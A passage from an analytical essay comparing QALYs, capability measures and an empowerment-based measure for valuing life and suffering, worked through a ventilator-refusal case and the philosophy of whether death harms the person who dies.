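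### Should the public or patients supply the weights?

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) restates the rule that quality-of-life weights must be based on the choices of a representative sample of the UK population.

The usual argument for asking the public, rather than patients, to value health states is that the public pays for the health service and any of its members might one day need it. Patients with one disease also have a reason to give answers that make their own treatment look valuable. Healthy people don't know which illness they'll get, so they have less reason to favour one.

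But they also don't know what the illness is like. Half of Hall and colleagues' respondents were 33 or younger, 112 of the 200 were women, and most had no health problems, yet they were valuing prostate cancer, which typically affects men aged 65 to 79. The written descriptions can also be inaccurate. Before the survey, the researchers interviewed four patients, who reported few symptoms other than urinary ones, whereas clinicians and nurses described fatigue and bone pain as very common. The patients may have been less ill than those the clinicians had in mind, but a respondent who knows only the written description can't tell.

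People who live with a disability often adapt to it and give life with it a higher quality weight than outsiders do. Using their weights instead of the public's would raise the value of treatments that prolong life with the disability and lower the value of treatments that relieve it. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.5 and patients give it 0.8. With the patients' weight, an extra year of life with the condition is worth 0.8 QALYs instead of 0.5, but a cure is worth 0.2 QALYs a year instead of 0.5.

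Patients' weights wouldn't settle the woman's case either. Most people who can report on long-term ventilation accepted it and survived. If their average weight were 0.5, ventilation would score 1 QALY against 0.2 for comfort care, but that average would leave out everyone who refused ventilation. Seriously ill patients don't have to imagine their own state to rate it, but their answers also vary widely.

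Results also depend on what people are asked. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the British health economics research organisation OHE, explains that people think about their own health in a time trade-off, but about how the health service should spend its money in a survey about priorities. In surveys about priorities, many prefer improving the quality of life of people near death to extending their lives. Someone might want every extra month for herself and still want the service to spend its money on relieving pain. Neither preference is a mistake, but a committee that uses only the time trade-off won't learn how people want the health service to spend its money.

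### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives?

Suppose a drug gives two people ten more years. One is otherwise in full health, and the other has a lasting disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6. The drug produces 10 QALYs for the first person and 6 for the second. At £25,000 per QALY, that justifies spending £250,000 on the first and £150,000 on the second. The disabled person may want to live just as much, and the drug works just as well for her. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because a person who has the bad luck to be disabled then has a weaker claim to life-saving treatment as a result.

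The bedridden person with a weight of 0.028 is a more extreme case. Ten more years of her life came to 0.28 QALYs under the old value set, which would justify spending no more than £9,800 even at the top of today's threshold range. Weights below zero create a different kind of problem, because longer survival then counts as harm whether or not the person wants it. Schneider's *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* includes a 2022 paper that objects to states worse than dead and calls the QALY "ableist" in its title.

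Negative weights can make the measure match the preference of the woman who refuses the ventilator, but they can also count survival against another patient in the same state who is desperate to go on living. The two patients differ in what they want, and a weight from a public survey doesn't include that information.

Defenders reply that committees don't compare individuals in this way. NICE decides whether to fund a drug for a group of patients with the same disease, and a wheelchair user in that group gets the drug on the same terms as everyone else. This answers the objection for a drug that treats a common cancer, but not for one that prolongs life in a muscle-wasting disease, because nearly everyone in that group is disabled.

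A more persuasive reply is that the same low weight that reduces the value of extending life with a condition also increases the value of relieving the condition. If every disabled person's life had a weight of 1, a treatment that restored someone's ability to walk would produce no QALYs.

NICE's change of value set is a test of this reply. The new set generally gives higher weights, particularly to severe states, and the average weight over all possible profiles rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with it. QALY gains rose in all 17 cancer cases, by 12.5% on average, because those drugs mainly lengthened life. In 11 cases, a drug for another disease improved quality of life without lengthening life, and QALY gains fell in all of them, by 37.5% on average. In the other 11 cases, a drug for another disease did both, and gains rose in seven and fell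 in four.

For example, if an untreated patient's quality weight rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and a treated patient's rises only from 0.8 to 0.85, the benefit of treatment shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3 a year. But an extra year of life without improvement in health becomes worth 0.55 instead of 0.4.

The drugs that fared worse included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and severe skin diseases. NICE acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and said it would promote the flexibility its methods already allow. Higher weights therefore don't help all disabled people. But this doesn't answer Harris's objection, because a disabled person who needs a life-saving drug gains nothing from the high value placed on a different treatment that would relieve her disability.

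### Counting added years alike

The equal value of life years gained addresses the objection by giving every added year the same weight, about 0.85, which is typical of the general population. It counts time that a patient would have lived anyway as the QALY does, so relieving pain during that time still matters. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, has reported this measure alongside the QALY since 2018.

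Ventilation gives the woman another 20 months, or 1.67 years, which count as 1.42 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). It also changes the quality of the four months she would have had at home. At a ventilator weight of −0.1, those months lose 0.7 × 4/12 = 0.23 QALYs, so ventilation yields 1.18 more QALYs than comfort care. The table gives this difference at several weights. A negative number means that comfort care yields more QALYs.

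| Weight of life on the ventilator | Advantage in QALYs | Advantage with equal value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.567 (worst state in the UK value set) | −1.33 | 1.03 |
| −0.1 | −0.40 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.243 (average for very bad health) | 0.29 | 1.30 |

With equal value, ventilation always ranks above comfort care. The order would reverse only if the quality weight for life on the ventilator were below −3.65, and no British questionnaire answer can produce a weight below −0.567.

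Like empowerment, the equal-value measure counts added time as valuable however it feels. In the woman's case, it favours survival more firmly than a simple sum of empowerment, which would be higher under comfort care if the ventilator left her with less than 0.67 bits a month. The equal-value measure leaves out both her distress and her loss of control during the added months.

The measure also can't distinguish between two drugs that each add five years, one in comfort and one in constant pain, if neither affects the time before that, though a patient choosing between them would care about the difference. The institute reports the measure alongside the QALY, which is more sensible than replacing one with the other, because a committee can tell from a large gap between them that the result depends on the value given to life in poor health.

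### The rules in England and the United States

England still uses the QALY, but in 2026 it changed the quality weights and raised the threshold, which had been £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE now lists the increase as complete. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* reports NICE's estimate that the higher threshold will allow it to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year.

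Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reported for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it was adopting the new value set. The association represents drug companies and so has a stake in the outcome. Like NICE, the association found that the effects varied by type of disease when it checked 71 past appraisals. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, report that transitional arrangements apply. When NICE proposed the change in April, it said it wouldn't reopen old recommendations solely because of the new weights.

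American law restricts the use of the QALY much more. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from deciding what it covers with a threshold based on cost per QALY, or on any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave Medicare power to negotiate some drug prices. In those negotiations, Medicare may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending anyone else's.

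In 2024 the federal health department issued a broader rule under the Rehabilitation Act, the main law against disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. It bars organisations that receive the department's money from denying someone care, or offering it on worse terms, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The rule doesn't name QALYs, but it could apply to a hospital that used a low or negative weight to withhold a ventilator from a disabled patient who wanted one. It doesn't authorise a hospital to ventilate a patient who refuses.

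## Do measures based on capability handle suffering better?

Some health economists consider the QALY too narrow because it measures only health, so they have built measures of capability, meaning what a person is able to do or be. These differ from measures of empowerment, though the two ideas sound similar, because the capability questionnaires list things that matter in a life, including enjoyment.

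The idea of capability comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished capabilities from "functionings", the things a person actually does or is. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the first could eat. Sen objected to judging people's lives by satisfaction alone, partly because deprived people often learn to want less.

*Applying the Capability Approach in Health Economic Evaluations* (Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) describes how this criticism reached health economics. Health economists accepted that satisfaction wasn't the only thing worth counting, but in practice they replaced it with another single quantity, health, and tried to maximize that. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) gives two examples of what a measure of health can miss. A wheelchair may not improve an older person's health,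 but it gives her much more independence. A programme that reduces drinking may make the neighbours feel safer even if their health stays the same.

### A list of what matters

ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults, covers five capabilities: stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement, and enjoyment. According to *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, its statements begin with "I am able to" or "I can have", so that people report what they are able to do or have. Each capability has four levels, from none to full.

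ICECAP-O is the version for people over 65. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* lists the measure's headings as attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control. "Role" means doing things that make a person feel valued, and it replaces achievement and progress. Researchers interviewed people to find out what belonged on each list.

*The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that Martha Nussbaum prefers one fixed list of capabilities, while Sen would draw up a list for each context. The first item on Nussbaum's list, quoted in *Premature Death as a Normative Concept*, is being able to live to the end of a life of normal length. The woman with lung disease is 78 and may already have lived that long, so even a list that starts with survival wouldn't necessarily give much weight to another 20 months.

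Heitzig and Potham also name Sen as the inspiration for their measure of human power, but they don't use a list of capabilities. Under an axiom they call neutrality, being certain to breathe easily adds as much to a person's power as being certain to gasp for breath.

They give two reasons for avoiding a list. An AI system would need a deep understanding of what things mean to people, and compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult. The second reason is weaker because ICECAP's designers did compile lists through interviews, although they ended up with different ones for different groups. As for the first, a patient can report her capabilities today, but an assistant comparing treatments would have to predict what she'd report in six months. Still, it doesn't take an especially deep understanding to predict that a woman who is fighting for breath will report little enjoyment.

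A list also removes the need to decide whether each television channel is a separate outcome. Having fifty channels counts for more than having one only if it lets her enjoy herself more or improves her life under another heading on the list.

### How people weight the list

Flynn and colleagues used a method called best-worst scaling to find out how much each capability matters to the British public. Their 413 respondents each read 16 short descriptions of a life, which combined the five capabilities at different levels, and picked the best and worst thing about each life. For example, a respondent might pick full independence as the best thing about a life and very little love as the worst.

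The weights come from how often people pick each statement. In the simplest case, people choose the worse of two statements, and a share p of them choose the first. A standard choice model then puts the difference in value between the two at:

difference = ln [p ÷ (1 − p)]

If three people in four say that having no love is worse than having no independence, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they split evenly, the difference is 0. Flynn and colleagues estimated values for all 20 statements together. They also allowed for some people answering less consistently than others, because erratic answers can look like weak preferences. They then rescaled the values so that the lowest levels on the five headings add up to 0 and the highest levels add up to 1.

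| Capability | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
| Enjoyment | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

The few negative entries are a by-product of the rescaling, and no combination of answers scores below 0.

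Respondents picked having no enjoyment as the worst statement more often than any other except having no love, friendship or support. But someone who cannot have any enjoyment, and has full capability in everything else, still scores 0.82, so a year of that life counts as almost ten months of full capability.

Some people would say that a life with no possibility of pleasure is worth much less than that, because being unable to feel pleasure makes everything else in life less valuable. The weights can't reflect this view because they are added together, and Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method couldn't estimate how one capability changes the value of another.

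### Death and the bottom of the scale

A dead person has no capabilities and so scores 0, but Flynn and colleagues stress that a living person who scores 0 isn't necessarily in a state as bad as death. Their respondents never compared any of the lives with being dead, or traded years of life to avoid one.

The designers chose this because they wanted to identify people in great need, and they didn't intend the score as a "super-QALY" for trading length of life against quality. Teams working on social care and adolescent health instead used time trade-offs to place death at 0. So a broad measure of well-being could include states worse than dead if its designers wanted it to.

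Researchers nevertheless combine ICECAP scores with time. The University of Bristol's *Use of ICECAP in decision making* explains that multiplying a score by the years a person spends at that level gives "years of full capability". The years after death add nothing, because a dead person has no capability.

Suppose the woman's capability weight is 0.15 on the ventilator and 0.6 at home. Ventilation gives her 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 years of full capability, and comfort care gives her 4/12 × 0.6 = 0.20. Ventilation scores higher, although she refuses it.

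The result would reverse if her weight on the ventilator were below 0.1, the same break-even point as in the QALY calculation. So the calculation can favour refusal, but 0.1 is easy to exceed. By the British weights, someone who has no stability, autonomy, achievement or enjoyment, but can have a little love, friendship and support, scores 0.12, or 0.24 over two years. If she can have a lot of love, friendship and support, she scores 0.25, or 0.50 over two years. Having a devoted daughter would therefore give the ventilator a much higher total, however the woman felt about being on it.

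The floor at 0 causes a separate problem, because the capability scale gives her no way to record that she considers life on the ventilator worse than death. If her doctors can postpone the ventilator until the end of her four months at home, those months contribute 0.20 whether or not she then accepts it. Another 20 months on the machine would add 0.25 at a weight of 0.15 and nothing at a weight of 0, so refusal could tie with acceptance but never score higher. In QALYs, a ventilator weight of −0.1 would subtract 0.17 from her total.

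### Sufficient capability

Mitchell and colleagues propose aiming to bring people up to a sufficient level of capability instead of maximizing the total. Health economists can then count years of sufficient capability and ignore improvements above the threshold. One threshold, proposed by Kinghorn, is the third of the four levels on every heading, which corresponds to a score of 0.85 in the British weights. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes* (2026) used this threshold in a trial with lonely and socially isolated people.

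This does not change the order of the woman's treatments. Both of her weights are below the threshold, so if a year at 0.85 counts as one sufficient year, ventilation gives her 0.35 sufficient years and comfort care gives her 0.24.

The approach's use of a threshold has drawn criticism. *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden* points out that people above the threshold still receive free schooling and subsidized health care, and that many of them might fall below it if they lost these benefits. It adds that there is little research on where to put a threshold. *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?* says that theories of this kind generally face difficulty because a threshold makes a sharp moral difference between people just above and just below it, and is hard to place without being arbitrary.

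Mitchell, writing alone, replies that a sufficiency target may address efficiency and fairness together, without a second objective for reducing inequality. He also expects capability measures to favour treatments for mental illness and severe conditions. His argument is a reasonable case for giving priority to the worst off, but it doesn't establish where the threshold should be. Kinghorn used group deliberation to set the threshold, which makes it less arbitrary than a figure chosen by researchers alone. The Swedish objection matters more when a government is considering withdrawing a service than when it is choosing which new one to fund.

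### Suffering near the end of life

A third questionnaire, the ICECAP Supportive Care Measure, asks directly about suffering. It has seven headings: choice, love and affection, physical suffering, emotional suffering, dignity, support, and preparation for death. *Assessing the capability to experience a 'good death'* says the designers kept the list short because respondents would be vulnerable and a long list would be hard to weight.

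The two headings on suffering measure how often a person suffers, from "always" to "rarely". This departs a little from Sen's distinction, because they record what she feels and not what she could feel. A patient who turns down morphine to stay alert for her family gets a lower score for physical suffering, even though relief was available to her. But on this questionnaire, a drug that ended the woman's pain for good does at least as well as a pump that let her switch it on and off, whereas empowerment oddly favoured the pump.

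Suffering receives modest weight. In *German tariffs for the ICECAP-Supportive Care Measure* (2021), Dams, Huynh and colleagues surveyed 2,996 adults online, using best-worst questions and choices between two full descriptions of the end of life. When answers to both types of question are combined, someone who always suffers physically and emotionally but has the best level of everything else scores about 0.85. The best-worst answers alone give 0.77. Losing all dignity lowers the combined score by 0.21, twice as much as constant physical suffering.

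Only about 4% of these respondents said they had a life-limiting illness. In an earlier British survey of 6,020 people, physical suffering mattered more than it did in Germany, so the German figures may understate how much weight a British patient's pain would get.

One German result did fall below 0. Respondents treated constant emotional suffering as slightly less bad than frequent emotional suffering, so a person who often suffers emotionally and is at the lowest level on everything else got a combined score of about −0.02. Dams and colleagues suspected that the German wording blurred the difference between the two levels, and reset the score to 0. The negative score wouldn't have meant a state worse than dead, because death isn't one of the points that fix the scale.

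### What seriously ill patients report

*A think-aloud study of the feasibility of patients with end-stage organ failure* (Nwankwo, Coast and colleagues, 2022) tested the Supportive Care Measure with hospital patients, some of whom had advanced lung disease like the woman in the example. The patients said what they were thinking as they answered. The study showed that patients this ill could complete the measure, but it doesn't establish what their scores mean.

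Two studies compared the scores with the EQ-5D, the questionnaire behind most QALYs. *An analysis of the construct validity and responsiveness of the ICECAP-SCM capability wellbeing measure* (Myring, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used answers from 68 patients, most of them with cancer, at three British hospices. The average was 0.66 on the Supportive Care Measure and 0.46 on the EQ-5D, but these averages aren't directly comparable because 0 means something different on each scale. The correlation between the two scores was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a patient's score on one questionnaire was a fairly poor predictor of their score on the other.

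The two questionnaires' results matched much more closely for emotional suffering than for physical suffering. Ignoring the sign, emotional suffering had a correlation of 0.74 with the EQ-5D's anxiety and depression heading, but physical suffering had a correlation of only 0.24 with its pain and discomfort heading. Physical suffering was more closely related to weakness or lack of energy on a separate symptom list (0.51), so for these patients it may have meant exhaustion at least as much as pain. Breathlessness, which has no EQ-5D heading, had a correlation of 0.44 with the overall capability score.

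Thirty-six patients answered again after four weeks. Myring and colleagues grouped them by whether their quality of life had improved or worsened on another questionnaire, designed for people with life-threatening illness. The capability score rose by an average of 0.07 among those who had improved and fell by an average of 0.08 among those who had worsened, so it does respond to changes in patients' quality of life.

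Saly, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric properties of the ICECAP-SCM capability-wellbeing measure in specialist palliative care units*, studied a larger group, 228 inpatients in 12 Austrian hospitals. About nine in ten had cancer. The average capability score was 0.8 and the average EQ-5D weight was 0.4, and the correlation between the two was 0.35. At least two-thirds of patients gave the best possible answer on each of the five headings that don't concern suffering.

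Pain lowered the capability score, but not by much. The 25 patients who reported severe pain averaged 0.72, compared with 0.85 for the 76 who reported none. Saly and colleagues suggest that some patients may have adapted to their condition, and that the four answer levels may be too coarse. They conclude that the questionnaire may not give staff enough information about physical suffering. But it does cover emotional and practical support, which the EQ-5D mostly leaves out.

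These patients were also probably better off than most people in such units. Only 293 of 2,289 potential patients took part, and staff left out those who were too unwell or distressed.

In some evaluations of treatments, QALYs and capability measures move in opposite directions. *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions* reviewed ten evaluations that reported a capability measure as a secondary outcome. In one on diabetic foot ulcers, QALYs fell and capability rose. In another on declining health in older people, the reverse happened. The Dutch guidelines for long-term care suggest using ICECAP alongside the QALY, which at least makes such differences visible.

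The disagreement in the Austrian study matters most for the woman on the ventilator. The German public's EQ-5D weights put 33 of the 228 patients in states worse than dead, but no patient had a capability score below about 0.2. If the woman scored 0.2 on the ventilator, her 24 months there would equal 0.40 years of full capability. Four months at home would equal 0.33 years, even with a perfect score.

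## Is death bad because it ends experience or because it ends options?

Empowerment, capability scores and the QALY all give a dead person 0, but none of them explains what is bad about dying. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought being dead wasn't bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) reconstructs his argument from the premise that only pleasant experiences are good in themselves and only painful ones are bad in themselves. Being dead isn't an experience and doesn't cause any, because the person no longer exists. Epicurus also seems to have assumed that an event can harm a person only by giving her something bad. On these assumptions, being dead doesn't harm her.

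A painful death can still be bad on this argument, since the dying person feels the pain. But the argument also implies that death can't be good for anyone, so the woman with lung disease would gain nothing by avoiding 20 months of distress. That is hard to believe, because what an event prevents can matter as much as what it causes. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents suffering, even if it gives him no pleasure. Being unconscious during a celebration would be bad for him because he would miss the joy.

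Nagel (1970), in *Death*, defended a deprivation account, arguing that if death is an evil, it is because of what it takes away and not because being dead is unpleasant. Shakespeare has been dead much longer than Proust, but nobody thinks death has therefore been worse for him. According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, philosophers who think death can harm people now largely agree that it does so by depriving them of good things.

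Bergstrom (2014) sets out a version by the philosopher Fred Feldman. The value of a life for a person is everything in it that is good for her minus everything that is bad for her. The harm of dying at a particular time is then:

harm = value of the life she would otherwise have had − value of the life she had

If the remaining years would have been bad on balance, the result is negative and death benefits her. If the good and bad in those years would have cancelled out, the result is zero.

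The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. In one version, she would otherwise have had 25 good years and then five years of suffering. With invented values of 0.9 for a good year and −0.2 for a bad one, the years she loses would have been worth 22.5 − 1 = 21.5, so death is bad for her. In the other version, she would have had 25 bad years and then five good ones. If those five were worth 0.5 each, the years she loses would have been worth −5 + 2.5 = −2.5, so dying at 25 is good for her.

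QALYs can represent the value of a life in the woman's case. If ventilation has a quality weight of −0.1, 24 months of it give her −0.2 QALYs, while four months of comfort care give her 0.2. The harm of dying after four months instead of 24 is therefore −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 QALYs, which is a benefit because it is negative.

The answer also depends on which other life she might have had. Compared with ten more years with healthy lungs, her death is a serious loss. Nagel thought that missing a possibility stops being a misfortune if the possibility is too remote. Critics of the deprivation account similarly argue that although most people would be better off as geniuses, few are harmed by not being one. This makes it hard to know how much to mourn the woman, but it matters less for her decision, because nobody can offer her healthy lungs.

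Philosophers also disagree about when death harms someone. Ben Bradley argues that it makes her worse off during the time she would have been enjoying life. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a dead person, like a bag of concrete, has no level of well-being, not even 0. Feldman avoids this problem by comparing two whole lives, so she doesn't need to have a level of well-being after she dies. On his approach, a 0 for the months after death only means that they add nothing to her life. A long-term empowerment measure that adds a penalty for every month after death goes further, and treats death as a misfortune that grows over time, which Nagel thought was not true of Shakespeare's death.

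### The option-loss account

Empowerment goals imply a different view, the option-loss account, on which death is bad because it ends everything a person could do. If bits are simply added up, the loss from dying now is the empowerment she would have had in each of the n months she would otherwise have lived:

loss = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

Empowerment is never negative, so by this measure death is a loss for anyone who could still act, however much she suffers. If the woman accepts ventilation and dies after 4 months instead of 24, she loses 20 months × 2 bits = 40 bit-months.

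A shorter life with far more options can still score higher than a longer one, but the death itself counts as a loss.

Nagel's essay can seem to support a similar conclusion. He counts perception, desire, activity and thought as benefits in themselves, and says that what remains of experience when its particular good and bad elements are set aside is "emphatically positive". An older summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article says he thinks death is always an evil because continued life "always makes good things accessible", which sounds even more like a view about options. The current article takes him to hold that the value of experience outweighs any amount of misery, and objects that people sensibly choose to be unconscious during surgery. But Nagel himself allows that enough particular evils can perhaps outweigh the benefits of being alive.

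The quality weight of −0.1 for life on the ventilator is already measured relative to being dead. If the woman values consciousness for its own sake, the weight reflects that, and adding a fixed amount for each conscious year would count it twice. The added amount would also have to be more than 0.24 a year to reverse her comparison, because at 0.24 both treatments come to 0.28.

### Three test cases

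Suppose a man can bring about any one of 1,024 outcomes each month, which is 10 bits of empowerment, but he is in severe pain in all of them. Each month he lives is worth a great deal on the option-loss account, but makes his life worse on the deprivation account.

His choices may still be worth something to him. Suppose the outcomes have quality weights spread evenly from −0.5 to −0.1. A random outcome would be worth −0.3 on average, and he can choose the one worth −0.1. Being able to choose therefore improves his situation by 0.2, but it can't make his life better than the best outcome available. Another 1,024 outcomes no better than these would add one bit of empowerment without helping him. If he can also refuse life support, that option is worth 0, which makes it his best. An empowerment measure that includes this option would count it as one outcome among 1,025, and would count using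 it as the loss of all the others.

The second case is someone who is permanently unconscious. Nagel observes that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and spending twenty years in a coma before dying without waking up. The two accounts agree here, because a person in such a coma has neither experiences nor options to lose.

The two accounts disagree again if she is conscious but has no control. She might be unable to affect anything around her, or even signal yes or no, but still enjoy hearing her daughter read to her. Her empowerment is 0, so on the option-loss account she would lose nothing by dying, while on the deprivation account she would lose every pleasant afternoon she had left. The option-loss account is as wrong about her as it is about the man in pain, but this time it gives survival too little weight.

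The third case is a person in a bad state who might recover. Preserving options looks much more sensible here, and we can use QALYs to explain why.

### The value of waiting

Suppose ventilation gives the woman a chance p of a recovery worth 5 QALYs, on top of the −0.2 QALYs from her time on the machine. Ventilation then beats comfort care if:

−0.2 + 5p > 0.2, so p > 0.08

She can reasonably accept two years that are worse than being dead only if her chance of recovery is above 8%, because a smaller chance doesn't make up for them.

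She loses less by waiting if she can stop early. Suppose her doctors will know after three months whether she is going to recover, and she can have the ventilator withdrawn if she isn't. In three months at a weight of −0.1, she would lose only 0.025 QALYs. Even if she would die without any time at home after it was withdrawn, trying the ventilator is worthwhile when −0.025 + 5p > 0.2, which means her chance of recovery, p, is above 4.5%.

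| Value of recovery | Chance needed, 24 months of ventilation | Chance needed, three-month trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 QALY | 40% | 22.5% |
| 2 QALYs | 20% | 11.3% |
| 5 QALYs | 8% | 4.5% |
| 10 QALYs | 4% | 2.3% |

A badly injured 25-year-old might have 40 QALYs to gain. On the same assumptions, a 1% chance of gaining them would justify 24 months of ventilation. Continuing ventilation at those odds is good advice for a young person in a crisis, and it resembles the advice to keep your options open.

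But on the deprivation account, the reason to wait is that waiting may lead to something worth having. That reason weakens as p falls and disappears when p is zero. On the simple sum of bits, ventilation scores higher, 48 to 16, even when p is zero, and a chance of recovery widens the gap. So the two approaches agree in the cases that make preserving options seem wise, but disagree when there is no realistic prospect of a life the patient would want.

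### Interests that weaken over time

The calculation assumes that a future recovery is worth the same to the woman now, no matter how much she changes before then. McMahan rejects this assumption in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. He thinks the strength of a person's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and how closely her mind now is connected to her mind then, through memories, beliefs, desires and character.

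McMahan's main objection to measuring the harm of death simply by the amount of good life lost is that the worst time to die would then be immediately after coming into existence. A fetus of 28 weeks would suffer a greater misfortune by dying than a teenager would, which he finds very hard to accept. On his account, the fetus loses more good life but has a much weaker interest in it, because it has almost no mental connection to the adult it would become.

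Suppose illness would change the woman so much that a recovery mattered only half as much to her now. Its value would fall from 5 QALYs to 2.5, and the chance of recovery she needed would rise from 8% to 16%.

The importance of suffering may not shrink in the same way. McMahan imagines someone who will be tortured immediately after all his memories, beliefs and desires are erased, while his brain stays conscious throughout. It still seems rational for him to fear the torture, although bare continuity of consciousness would give him little or no reason to look forward to a distant benefit. If that is right, the months on the ventilator count in full while the recovery counts for less, which strengthens the case for comfort care.

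The philosopher John Broome objects that this account ranks lives in a circle. He writes a life as a list of the values of its periods. Adding up the values makes (1, −1, 4) better than (1, 1, 1), which is better than (1), a life that ends after the first period. But suppose a person at the end of the first period is only weakly connected to the third, so that its value of 4 counts for 0.8 to her. Her interest in going on is then −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so she seems better off with (1) than with (1, −1, 4).

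McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, replies that the first two comparisons rank whole lives, while the last concerns her interests at a particular moment, so the comparisons don't contradict each other. The reply is logically consistent, but it means that a patient can have good reason to refuse a painful treatment that would make her life as a whole better. McMahan accepts this, and also that someone at 30 could have reason to stop himself from refusing such a treatment at 90.

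### Reasons to go on living

Bernard Williams looked at what people want instead of how much good they will get. He distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from those that aren't, which he called categorical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who wants to die but may still want to be fed and clothed for as long as she lives. Those conditional desires give her no reason to live. A father's desire for his daughter to have a good start in life is categorical. He wants this whether or not he will be around, and it gives him a reason to stay alive so that he can help her.

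Counting options doesn't capture this difference. The woman on the ventilator can choose whether the television is on, and if she is going to be there for two years, she would certainly rather have that choice. But it doesn't follow that she has any reason to be there. If she badly wanted to meet a grandchild due in ten months, that desire could justify accepting the ventilator, even if her quality weight were negative and her number of options stayed the same.

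Williams also thought it was good that people aren't immortal, because anyone who lived long enough would eventually lose their categorical desires and become intolerably bored. They could acquire new ones, but their later life might then have too little to do with what they now want to live for. Nagel and others doubted that boredom was inevitable, and many people would happily let their interests change gradually over the centuries. I think most readers would agree that the critics have the stronger argument, at least for a healthy immortal. Even if the critics are right, the woman can still run out of reasons to live at 78 with several options left.

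### Velleman on whole lives and unwelcome options

The calculations above add up months, whether in QALYs or in bits. David Velleman argued in 1991 that such a sum can't give the value of a life, because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A quarrel means something different if it ends in reconciliation than if it never ends. So two lives could have the same mix of good and bad months, in a different order, and not be equally good.

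A chapter with the same title as Velleman's essay, *Well-Being and Time*, defends the opposite view, that a life's value is the good in it minus the bad, and that its story counts only when it affects how the person feels. The woman's case doesn't require a choice between the two views, but Velleman's would give her another way to explain a refusal. She might think 20 months of distress would be a poor ending to a life she is otherwise content with. Or she might accept those months to make peace with a son, and a monthly score would miss either reason.

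Velleman's other argument, in *Against the Right to Die* (first published in 1992), is directly about options. He separates two ways of valuing a patient's autonomy. One is to respect the patient's capacity to decide for himself, and the other is to make it a goal "to maximize his effective options". The second is very close to what an empowerment assistant would do, and Velleman thinks it can harm people even if they never make a mistake.

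He takes some of his examples from the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. A union leader who has no power to accept a pay cut is in a stronger bargaining position than one who does. A night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Someone invited to dinner can no longer simply be absent. She has to go or refuse, and refusing may be worse than never having been asked.

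Velleman applies this to euthanasia. A patient who has the option of dying can no longer stay alive by default, and may feel that she has to justify her existence to relatives who bear the cost of her care. She might then reasonably choose to die, even though she would have been better off without the option. He views refusing medical treatment differently, because people have a right not to be drugged or punctured against their will. That right may burden some patients with the same unwelcome choice, but he thinks society must accept this.

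An extra option can also make a person worse off. Once her doctors offer the ventilator, the woman can no longer die of her disease without having decided to, and she may have to defend that decision to her daughter. This doesn't mean they should keep the offer from her. But a count of options would reflect this kind of harm only if it reduced what the person could do later. It might reflect the harm to the cashier, since a robber could shoot him, but not the harm to the reluctant dinner guest.

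### Do options matter in themselves?

The best case for valuing options is that they matter in themselves, as well as for getting other things. Sen contrasts fasting with starving to suggest that being able to eat matters even to someone who doesn't eat. Nagel describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He is well cared for and doesn't mind his condition, yet most people would call it a severe misfortune for him. A measure of what he can do would capture much of this loss, which a measure of contentment would miss.

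Options may also help with a puzzle about the deprivation account. The Roman poet Lucretius pointed out that people don't regret the time before they were born, and concluded that they shouldn't fear the time after death. Nagel answered that nobody could have been born much earlier and still have been the same person, then admitted in a footnote that this seemed too sophisticated to explain such a simple difference in attitude. A simpler explanation is that people make plans they can carry out only in the future. Someone near death may reasonably mind that she can no longer shape her life, apart from the pleasures she will miss.

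These examples make it plausible that some freedom is good in itself, but they don't support counting every option equally. The starving man's lack of food matters because food is important, and the option of eating gravel wouldn't improve his position. Nagel's injured man has lost thought, understanding and adult relationships, which people value for more than the number of outcomes they make possible.

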